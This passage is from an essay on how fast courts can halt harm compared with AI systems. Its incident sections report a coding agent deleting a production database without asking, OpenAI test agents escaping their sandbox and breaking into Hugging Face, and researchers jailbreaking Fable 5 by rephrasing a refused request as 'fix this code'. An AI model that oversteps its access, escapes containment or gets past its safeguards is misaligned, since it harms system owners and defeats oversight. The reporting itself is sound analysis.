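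The detainees had also gone to the Supreme Court. Shortly before 1:00 a.m. on April 19, about when Hendrix's 24 hours would have run out, it ordered the government not to remove anyone in the group until further notice. The justices had not waited for the government's response either, and Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected to this. He also objected that the Court had acted in the middle of the night, within eight hours of receiving the application, without letting the lower courts rule.

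The Court explained its order on May 16. A federal statute allows an immediate appeal when a trial judge refuses an injunction, and earlier cases extend this to orders with the same practical effect. The majority held that Hendrix's 14 hours and 28 minutes of "inaction" amounted to a refusal because the detainees faced imminent and severe harm. It noted that the government had said in another case that it could not bring back a man it had sent to El Salvador by mistake. It also cited later evidence that officials had driven detainees toward an airport on the afternoon of April 18 before returning them.

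Alito thought this was unfair to Hendrix because he had been working diligently on a difficult question and reasonably wanted to hear from the government. Judge James Ho made the same case more angrily when the dispute returned to the Fifth Circuit. Writing separately in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025), he said that Hendrix had only 42 minutes, from the lawyers' ultimatum to their deadline. Hendrix was also presiding over a criminal trial with several child victims at the time. The Supreme Court had started counting just after midnight, but Ho objected that "this is a district court—not a Denny's". He argued that if judges must now watch for filings all night, Congress should pay for the staff.

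Ho pointed out that some justices had complained in 2021 about having too little time to decide an emergency application, even though they had nine days. The comparison is not very persuasive, because that case concerned healthcare workers in Maine who objected to a vaccine requirement, and a worker who wrongly loses a job can get it back with lost pay. The detainees might have been beyond the reach of any US court by the next morning.

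Ho's argument about the danger of hearing only one side is stronger. The government might have had evidence that no flight was planned, or that the detainees' lawyers had misunderstood the notices their clients had received. A judge who rules without hearing such evidence has to rely on whichever party got to court first. Forty-two minutes is also too short to decide whether a president may use a wartime law against a gang.

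Neither way of counting, however, accounts for when the planes might leave. If they could leave before the government's response was due, waiting for it meant letting the government win for the time being. Hendrix could have ordered that the detainees stay where they were for 24 hours, read the response, and then ruled. That would have given the government its hearing while keeping the detainees in Texas.

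Even a pause like this has drawbacks. The government later told the Supreme Court that some of the detainees had barricaded themselves in a housing unit for several hours and threatened to take hostages. But another day of detention was still much easier to remedy than a mistaken transfer to a foreign prison.

Under the ruling, a party that cannot get a trial judge to act should be able to treat the silence as a refusal and appeal, provided it can show that severe harm is imminent. A business dispute over money may not qualify, and the majority did not set 14 hours as a general deadline. Such a deadline would also be slow for an AI agent. At 500 disputed payments an hour, the claims agent would make about 7,200 of them in 14 hours and 28 minutes, before the appeal had begun.

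### Harvard and the Treasury payment systems

Other judges acted about as fast that year in cases that didn't involve planes. On May 22, 2025, the Department of Homeland Security revoked Harvard's permission to enroll international students. Harvard sued the next morning, and Judge Allison Burroughs issued a TRO within hours, before the government had responded. The order barred the government from enforcing the revocation. This was easier to obey than an order to turn planes around, because the harm came from an official decision that the government could leave unenforced.

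The Treasury case shows how a rushed order can be too broad. On the evening of Friday, February 7, 2025, 19 states sued to keep Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency out of the systems that handle federal payments. Judge Paul Engelmayer issued a temporary restraining order early on Saturday, without hearing from the government. It barred political appointees from the systems and told anyone who had already improperly obtained data from the systems to destroy their copies. The government complained that, read literally, the order shut out even the Treasury secretary. On Tuesday Judge Jeannette Vargas, who had taken over the case, changed the order to restore access for him and other Senate-confirmed officials.

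The judge might have avoided this mistake by talking to the government's lawyers on Friday night. The mistake did limited damage because another judge corrected it within days and career staff could keep the payments going. A similar mistake with an AI system could be more serious. For example, an order that barred "all company personnel" from a disputed model might lock out the engineers who monitor it for faults.

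### Why these courts could act so fast

The lawyers in *J.G.G.* had prepared in advance. They filed the lawsuit, with sworn statements from some of the detainees, almost 15 hours before the White House published the proclamation it challenged. Microsoft's lawyers were just as ready in the Waledac case, but after months of work. A developer that had just learned of a fault would have to start from nothing, unless it had already drafted the papers and knew which engineer could swear to the facts.

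The judges also knew what they had to prevent and roughly when it would happen. After the handover in El Salvador, a court could do little to protect the deportees. The case clearly could not wait until Monday, and a fixed date speeds up rulings on executions and elections in much the same way. A developer complaining of a steady stream of doubtful payments would have a stronger case for urgency if it could point to a particular event, such as a large batch due to leave at midnight.

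Finally, most of the judges' orders were simple. An order not to remove people takes no expert knowledge to write or follow, and it leaves the final decision open. Boasberg's morning order was of this kind, and officials complied almost at once. By evening the planes had left, and he had to order something harder, the reversal of an operation already under way in two other countries. The arguments over wording began then. Someone who wants a court to stop an AI agent should therefore ask before the agent's work has spread to other companies' systems, while a simple order to halt it would be enough.

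## How much AI systems do before anyone can reach a judge

The detainees' lawyers in *J.G.G.* had some warning of the harm they went to court to prevent, but people harmed by an AI system may get none. The four incidents below lasted between nine seconds and about eleven days. In the first three, the people responsible for the system wanted it to stop once they understood what it was doing, so a judge would have had no dispute to settle. Most of the delay in stopping it came from finding out what it was doing. In the fourth, anyone could see the harm from the start, and the company let it continue.

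### PocketOS

On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the live production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *AI and the Law*, an article by a litigator at the New York firm Wilk Auslander, the agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it without asking anyone. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same command wiped the backups stored alongside the database, and that the service was down for 30 hours.

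No court could have stopped the database deletion. Even Judge Boasberg's order took 100 minutes, more than 600 times as long as the deletion. A judge would also have had nothing to decide, since nobody had given the agent a correction order and nobody wanted the database gone. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, knew what had happened by the next day, when Crane published a long account of it online.

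The loss was largely reversible because the cloud provider, Railway, had separate disaster backups that the agent had not reached. Railway's chief executive helped PocketOS restore its data within an hour of joining the online discussion, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). The same article says full reconstruction was expected to take weeks, so the first recovery may have been incomplete.

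The time to irreversible harm was therefore much longer than nine seconds. It depended on how long Railway kept the disaster backups, which Crane does not seem to have known about at first. If Railway had refused to look for them, or had been about to overwrite them, PocketOS could have asked a judge to order Railway to preserve them. An order that took several days might still have come before Railway's scheduled deletion of old backups. It could not have restored the 30 hours the car rental businesses lost, but money could make up for most of that.

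### Knight Capital

In 2012, Knight Capital, a New Jersey trading firm, lost more than $460 million because of a program that ran for 45 minutes. The program did not use AI, but it acted much as a faulty AI agent might, sending orders to other people's systems without anyone approving each one.

In late July, Knight made a mistake while installing new code on the system that sent its orders to the stock market. The new code set off an old function that the firm no longer used but had never removed. The system then no longer registered when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more. According to an order against Knight by the SEC, the US market regulator, the system sent more than 4 million orders when the market opened on August 1 while trying to fill just 212. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about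 $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

That is an average of about 1,500 orders a second and $10 million of eventual losses a minute. The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. At that rate, Knight would have lost over $1.8 billion in the three hours that the lawyers in the claims-agent example spent on their papers, and the firm would probably have failed before anyone reached a courthouse.

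Knight had a chance to prevent the loss. Compliance Week reports that staff received 97 automated internal emails identifying a related error before the market opened. If an employee had understood them and halted the trading system, Knight might have lost nothing, and this would have helped more than even an instant court ruling.

The loss was also permanent. Knight could get rid of the unwanted shares only by selling them, and it had nobody to sue because the mistake was its own. The regulator's penalty came in October 2013, more than 14 months later. Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the firm's successor agreed to pay $12 million to settle allegations that Knight had lacked required safeguards. The penalty could only punish the firm, but the rule behind it could have prevented the loss, since it required Knight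 to have the safeguards in place before it started trading.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not recognize the intruders as its own models until ten days after the intrusion began.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alert comes from OpenAI's longer technical report, which Axios describes in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

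| Date in 2026 | Event | Days until OpenAI recognized its models |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents breaking the limits on their access | About 55 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | 23 |
| July 10 | The intrusion into Hugging Face begins | 10 |
| July 13 | The last day of the main intrusion | 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible | 4 |
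| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests | 1 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion | 0 |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly | – |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 events in the log of the intruders' actions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, later found in an independent review that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had previously thought that only one or two agents were involved.

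Hugging Face found the intrusion well before OpenAI did. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems by the time the two companies spoke. Hugging Face's staff used AI to analyze the log in hours, when such work would usually take days. They had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had done much of their work over a weekend, so the earlier alerts may have been slower.

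A quicker court would have made little difference. OpenAI took ten days to recognize its models, longer than the six days a federal judge typically takes to grant a temporary restraining order in a trade-secret case. Hugging Face could have sued unknown defendants, as Microsoft and Google did in the botnet cases, but it had already removed the agents from its own systems. The agents kept running until July 19, however, and spent the last week attacking OpenAI's own networks. A judge who ordered OpenAI on July 16 to halt its tests could have stopped them three days sooner, but Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI was the company to sue.

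Thirteen days passed between the June alert and the first access to Hugging Face, which is long enough to obtain many TROs. But only OpenAI knew about the alert and the on-duty staff's decision to let the test continue, so no outsider could have asked a judge to overrule it. OpenAI has since conceded that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Other developers may face the same problem. Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A developer in that position controls the agent and would normally want to stop it, so it most needs to learn of the hack quickly.

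Hugging Face repaired some of the damage by rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials, and it found no sign that anyone had tampered with the models and datasets it publishes. But the agents had downloaded four private code repositories, and some had copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face could not make that material secret again. A court can still help with this kind of harm weeks later, for example by ordering a company to delete its copies or keep its records. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents.

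### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that runs on Musk's social network, X. It gained an image feature on December 29, 2025. Two days later Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and users soon found they could get it to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so nobody needed an investigation to discover them.

The best estimate, from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, is that Grok made about three million sexualized images in eleven days. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the group sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made and classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized. The sample also included 101 sexualized images that probably showed children, which suggests a total of about 23,000. This second estimate is less precise because it is based on so few images.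 Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The New York Times made a lower estimate of at least 1.8 million in nine days, but it counted only images of women, while the campaign group also counted men and children. Differences in how they defined "sexualized" probably affected the counts too. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, calls all three million images non-consensual. This may be an overstatement, since a sample of images cannot show whether the people in them consented.

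Governments wanted Grok's image feature restricted, but its developer, xAI, and its operator, X, which belonged to the same business, kept it running. India's technology ministry told X on January 2 to fix the problem and report back within 72 hours. X limited image-making to paying subscribers on January 9, and Indonesia blocked Grok the next day. The first court order seems to have come on March 26, twelve weeks after the flood of images began, when an Amsterdam judge told xAI to stop Grok from undressing people in the Netherlands without their consent.

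The two estimates work out to between 200,000 and 270,000 images a day. At that rate, a faster court could have made a large difference if someone had asked for a temporary restraining order on January 2 and xAI had obeyed it at once.

- If the judge had ruled the same day, the order would have prevented seven days of images before X acted on January 9, or about 1.4 to 1.9 million.
- If the judge had taken the typical six days, the order would have prevented one day of images, or about 200,000 to 270,000.

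The real rate surely rose and fell, so these figures are rough. They also assume that the applicant could persuade a judge to restrict the feature for everyone. A woman who sued over pictures of herself might have won an order that protected only her, as the first five detainees did in *J.G.G.*

Regulators were not much faster than a court would have been. India issued a demand to the company within two days of Musk's post, but Grok went on making the images for another week.

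Even a late order could have removed some of the images. According to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the sample were still on X on January 15. Taking those down would have kept more people from seeing them, but it could not have deleted the copies that users had already saved or undone the distress of the people shown.

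### How much agents can do during a court's wait

AI agents have become much more capable since most of these incidents, and operators can run far more of them at once. The usual measure of their progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a time horizon of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour. The paper also reports that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software.

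At that pace, the time horizon would grow by about a third in the 47 days a preliminary injunction typically takes in a trade-secret case, and about twentyfold in the 15.6 months of the median federal lawsuit. A judge might therefore rule on an agent that its operator had long since replaced, and an order naming a particular model could be out of date the day it was signed.

The time horizon does not measure how long an agent runs or how much damage it could do, but it may affect how soon people notice a problem. Someone who gives an agent a 27-hour job will probably check on it less often than someone who gives it a ten-minute one. AI monitoring like Hugging Face's could offset this.

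METR also found that models are weaker on tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Choosing between a developer's stop order and an agency's demand is also a judgment that nobody can check automatically, so an agent's speed at writing code is little reason to trust its choice.

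Running many agents at once increases the work they can do while a court deliberates. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics, whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. As many as 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). That is at most 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of nonstop work by one agent.

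The table shows what a team of that size could do during three real waits: one day (some botnet orders), three days (a typical death-penalty application to the Supreme Court) and 17 days (Anthropic's injunction). The last column assumes, for illustration, that the agents make one irreversible mistake in every 10,000 agent-hours.

| Court's wait | Agent-hours | Equivalent in 88-hour runs | Irreversible mistakes |
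|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 240,000 | 0.3 | 24 |
| 3 days | 720,000 | 0.8 | 72 |
| 17 days | 4,080,000 | 4.6 | 408 |

In three days, the team could complete most of another project the size of the Navier–Stokes proof. In 17 days, it could finish four and get well into a fifth. Few operators could do this today, because the original run probably cost millions of dollars in computing. The agents were also working on a proof, which is harmless no matter how long it takes.

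The Hugging Face intrusion gives a better idea of what agents can do to someone else's systems. If all 700 agents had run without a break for six days, they would have worked about 100,000 agent-hours, though the true figure is probably much lower. A team of 10,000 would reach that total in ten hours, less than the 18 hours between the detainees' lawsuit and Boasberg's written order to halt the deportations.

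With this many agents, the harm may stop growing because they run out of things to do. If the insurer ran 10,000 copies of its claims agent, each making 500 disputed payments an hour, they would clear a queue of 100,000 claims in 72 seconds, before any judge could rule. Multiplying the payment rate by the court time would then overstate the damage, because further delay would add no new payments. The outcome would depend on how long the bank could still recall the payments already made. If it could do so for four hours, a judge who ruled as quickly as Boasberg did that morning could still save nearly all the money by ordering the insurer to recall the payments, provided that someone had noticed the problem and had the papers ready.

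## The US order to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its newest AI model, Claude Fable 5, three days after its release. Anthropic thought the model was safe enough to leave running, which makes this the clearest case so far of a state's correction order overriding a developer's judgment. The shutdown came about nine hours after the first demand that Anthropic describes. Nobody asked a judge to step in that day, and a judge would probably have refused, mainly because US law leaves courts little power over export controls.

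### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work. US officials helped test the safeguards before the release. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and the times from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

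| Date and time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable's safeguards |
| June 12, about 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department |
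| June 12, about 10:00 p.m. | Users lose access |
| June 23 | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| June 26 | The department lets selected organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

Accounts differ on when the 90-minute deadline began. If it began with the 1:00 p.m. call, it ended at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter. In Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a person close to the company says that officials first asked for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, around noon and had him on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes. If they gave the deadline to Amodei directly, it may have ended a little later. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a source who mentions the 90 minutes but gives no starting time, and who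 says that the company had heard of no security threat before then. But an administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, which would have given the company most of a day to consider it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever they were, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Lutnick seems to have wanted this. Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a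 Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening, in which Amodei said that Anthropic could not keep the model available under these terms and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

### What the two sides said about the danger

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, as Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, explained more fully over the weekend that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that made a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly turned to export controls when Amodei refused. There were also anonymous reports that a group linked to China had already used the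 jailbreak, but officials published no evidence for this, and Anthropic says they never mentioned it.

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also argued that no company can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so a government that recalled models on these grounds would have to recall them all.

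The security researcher Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, largely agreed. By her account, which Mowshowitz quotes, the researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security issues, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its fixes into scripts for testing the patches.

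Anthropic later acknowledged, as its first statement had not, that in one case Fable had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. When Anthropic ran the same task on eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, all of them could do it too. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others could easily repeat the test, and the result fits what Moussouris saw.

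The government's best reply is that the bypass mattered more than what the researchers did with it, because a better hacker might use the same trick to get past the safeguards and do something worse. Mowshowitz, who thinks the jailbreak was not real, suggests testing this on real, unpatched code in which Mythos had found an exploit that weaker models could not find. Testers would see whether someone using the trick on Fable did better than someone using an ordinary public model. The result would be more useful to a judge than either side's assurances, but nobody could have run the test properly between the 1:00 p.m. call and the shutdown.

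### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in the federal court in Washington, D.C., on June 23, eleven days after the shutdown. Legion was building its platform on Fable, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It argued in its complaint that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because AI moves so fast that a company cannot catch up after a suspension, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

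Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers and that no existing export control covered access to a model running in the cloud. Reports differ on whether Legion asked for emergency relief straight away. The Next Web says it planned to seek an injunction. Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) says that on June 23 Legion asked the court to restore its access while the case continued.

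No judge seems to have ruled on either the request or the lawsuit. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", which the courts have still not decided.

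Legion took longer to file than a typical judge would have taken to rule. If the judge had granted a TRO in six days, the median in trade-secret cases, it would have come on June 29, one day before the government gave way. A preliminary injunction as quick as the one Anthropic won against the Department of War would have come on July 10.

Winning might not have helped Legion much. Anthropic was not a party to the case, so the judge could have stopped the government from punishing Anthropic but could not have ordered Anthropic to restore Fable. Legion would also have had to explain why it could not manage for a few weeks with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had left running.

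### Could Anthropic have had a TRO that evening?

Anthropic probably had enough time to get an emergency order. The states in the Treasury case also sued on a Friday evening, and they had their order early the next morning. Anthropic's lawyers knew by about 1:00 p.m. that something was coming and could have started drafting before the letter arrived, as the detainees' lawyers did in *J.G.G.* They could also have made a decent case for irreparable harm, since a company can rarely recover lost sales from the federal government.

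More time or a quicker ruling would have reduced two of the obstacles. One was the lack of detail: Lutnick's letter did not describe the threat, so Anthropic would have had to guess what to rebut. It could have guessed fairly well, because by that evening it had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and an engineer could have testified that other models did the same things. But the government might have answered that it knew more than it could say in public, and no judge could have checked that overnight. Two weeks later, Anthropic had reviewed the evidence with officials and had its own test results. It also says that researchers from the Commerce Department's AI testing center agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

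The other was the danger of disobeying while Anthropic waited. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic could have left Fable on and argued that answering a foreigner's question is not an export, which Mowshowitz calls "absolutely bonkers". By obeying, it avoided the penalties but suffered the harm it would have asked a court to prevent. A TRO within an hour or two could have spared it most of this dilemma. Some risk would have remained, because an appeals court might have reversed the TRO and the government might then have sought penalties for the time it was in force.

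The most serious obstacle is in the export-control statute, and a faster court would not have removed it. People who challenge a federal agency normally rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or that the law does not authorize. Section 4821(a) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control functions, with two exceptions, from the APA's rules on judicial review. It also exempts them from the requirement to give notice and take public comments before making a rule.

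In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged a US decision to bar it from receiving US exports over alleged forced labor. Judge Katsas of the D.C. Circuit wrote that such a company can still argue that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. But it must show that the agency plainly broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute, not just that it misread the statute. Katsas quoted an earlier description of this kind of claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", and the company lost.

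The federal appeals court that covers San Francisco, where Anthropic is based, has been even less open to such challenges. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, it held that courts in effect cannot review the Commerce Department's export-control functions, because Congress has not waived the government's immunity from such suits. Anthropic would have done better to file in Washington, D.C., as Legion did.

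This rule matters because Anthropic's arguments would have been good in an ordinary case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who sends Fable a question never sees the model's code or weights (the numbers that make up the model), and that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Lutnick also cited a regulation about military intelligence users in particular countries to justify a ban on all foreigners. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) adds that some of those answers might themselves count as controlled technology, and considers the legal framework plausible on its face. In January, however, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests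 that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

Anthropic might well have won that argument under the APA. Without the APA, it would have needed to point to a clear prohibition, and the definition of "export" was too debatable to provide one. The mismatch over military intelligence would have helped little, because Katsas doubted that a breach of the department's own regulations could ever support an *ultra vires* claim.

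The most promising prohibition may be one that four House members, two from each party, raised in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process for identifying an emerging technology to control. But Lutnick had also cited a provision that allows "interim controls", and the government could argue that this let him act before completing that process. Anthropic could also have raised constitutional claims, such as free speech and due process, which section 4821(a) does not mention.

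Judges also generally accept the executive's view of national security, and in *Changji* Katsas gave extra deference to the government's reading of statutes that bear on it. The government would have had the same advantage when the judge weighed the hardships and the public interest, as the Navy did in the sonar case. More time might have helped Anthropic show that the threat was small, but the judge would still have deferred to the government.

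Finally, Anthropic had commercial and political reasons not to sue. It had just filed to sell shares to the public, it was already fighting the Pentagon over its supply-chain designation, and a second lawsuit might have ended the talks. When Legion sued, Anthropic told reporters that it was grateful for the administration's "ongoing partnership". The talks worked fairly well compared with litigation, ending the controls after 18 days. The textile company waited from July to November 2021 for a trial judge to refuse its injunction, and it lost its appeal in July 2022.

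Anthropic's best chance that evening was probably a brief administrative stay, which a judge can grant without deciding who is likely to win. But the judge would still have had to leave Fable running over the weekend, knowing it might be as dangerous as the government claimed.

### If the danger was real

A pause of that kind could have done lasting damage if Sacks was right. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. Attackers could have used every extra hour to find weaknesses in other people's software, and they would have kept what they found after Fable went offline. A mistaken shutdown also does harm, but most of it stops when the model comes back.

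Suppose there is a probability *p* that the danger is real. Leaving a dangerous model on does net harm *H* each day, and withdrawing a safe one costs *C* each day. While the court is deciding, withdrawal is the better choice if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*H* + *C*).

If a day of real danger is 20 times as bad as a day of needless shutdown, the order should stay in force when the chance that Fable is dangerous is above 1/21, or about 5%. A longer wait for the court makes a wrong choice more harmful, but it doesn't change this threshold if the daily harms stay the same. On these invented numbers, a judge would have had to be at least 95% sure that Fable was safe before pausing the government's order, and no judge could have been that sure by Friday night.

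Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion despite thinking the government's grounds were nonsense. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should have taken Fable down when officials asked and contested the request afterwards, because a later request may be better founded. The exception would be if officials clearly knew there was no jailbreak.

The argument is much weaker for Mythos 5. Its users were organizations that Anthropic had already vetted, so leaving it on was less risky. Withdrawing it also did more harm, because companies were using it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers did. Britain's AI Security Institute also lost access to both models while it was evaluating them. The government seems to have come to agree, since it restored Mythos first. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies got it back while Fable was still off (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online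 after a two-week government standoff*).

The ban on foreign staff may also have been counterproductive because, as Rozenshtein notes, keeping Anthropic's foreign employees away from a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it. A judge with a day or two to hear both sides might have left Fable off, let the vetted users keep Mythos, and exempted the people working on the repair. That would have protected the public from the reported jailbreak with much less disruption.

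### What Anthropic and outside lawyers proposed instead

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop an unsafe model. Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and for the government to have the power to block models that the tests showed to be unacceptably risky. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* says the tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei also wanted protection against political favoritism. After the shutdown, Anthropic asked for a process set out in law, based on technical facts and applied equally to every leading developer.

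With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. Its first proposal has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how much the jailbreak lets a user do that existing tools do not.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people could find or obtain it.

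If Moussouris and Anthropic are right about the facts, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion, because other models could do the same work, and fairly low on the third, because the researchers needed several manual steps. It might score high on the fourth, since programmers ask for "fix this code" every day. Scores like these would help a judge on the first evening, provided that the company whose model is in question does not do the scoring.

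The outside lawyers mostly asked for clearer rules. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined procedure if the government is going to switch models on and off. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests that the Commerce Department could, on its own, publish guidance on the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other companies' models might face the same restrictions. With such guidance, Anthropic would have known what it had to fix or rebut, but it would have had no greater right to go before a judge. Some later bills would require a court's approval.

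The settlement may do more to give a court time. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to test before a broad release. If officials object then, customers won't yet depend on the model and attackers won't be able to use it, so a judge could take a week to rule without either side losing much.

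## Anthropic v. Department of War: two courts and two interim answers

Anthropic did not sue over Fable 5, but three months earlier it had sued the same government in two courts at once. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, had labeled Anthropic a national security risk after the company refused to lift two limits on the military's use of Claude. A judge in San Francisco blocked most of the government's measures after 17 days, while judges in Washington refused after 28 days to suspend a closely related one.

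### How one contract dispute became two cases

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an online case file, the department asked in fall 2025 to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two because it did not believe Claude was safe for either purpose. The department ran Claude on its own systems, so it was both the operator and part of the government in this dispute.

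On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

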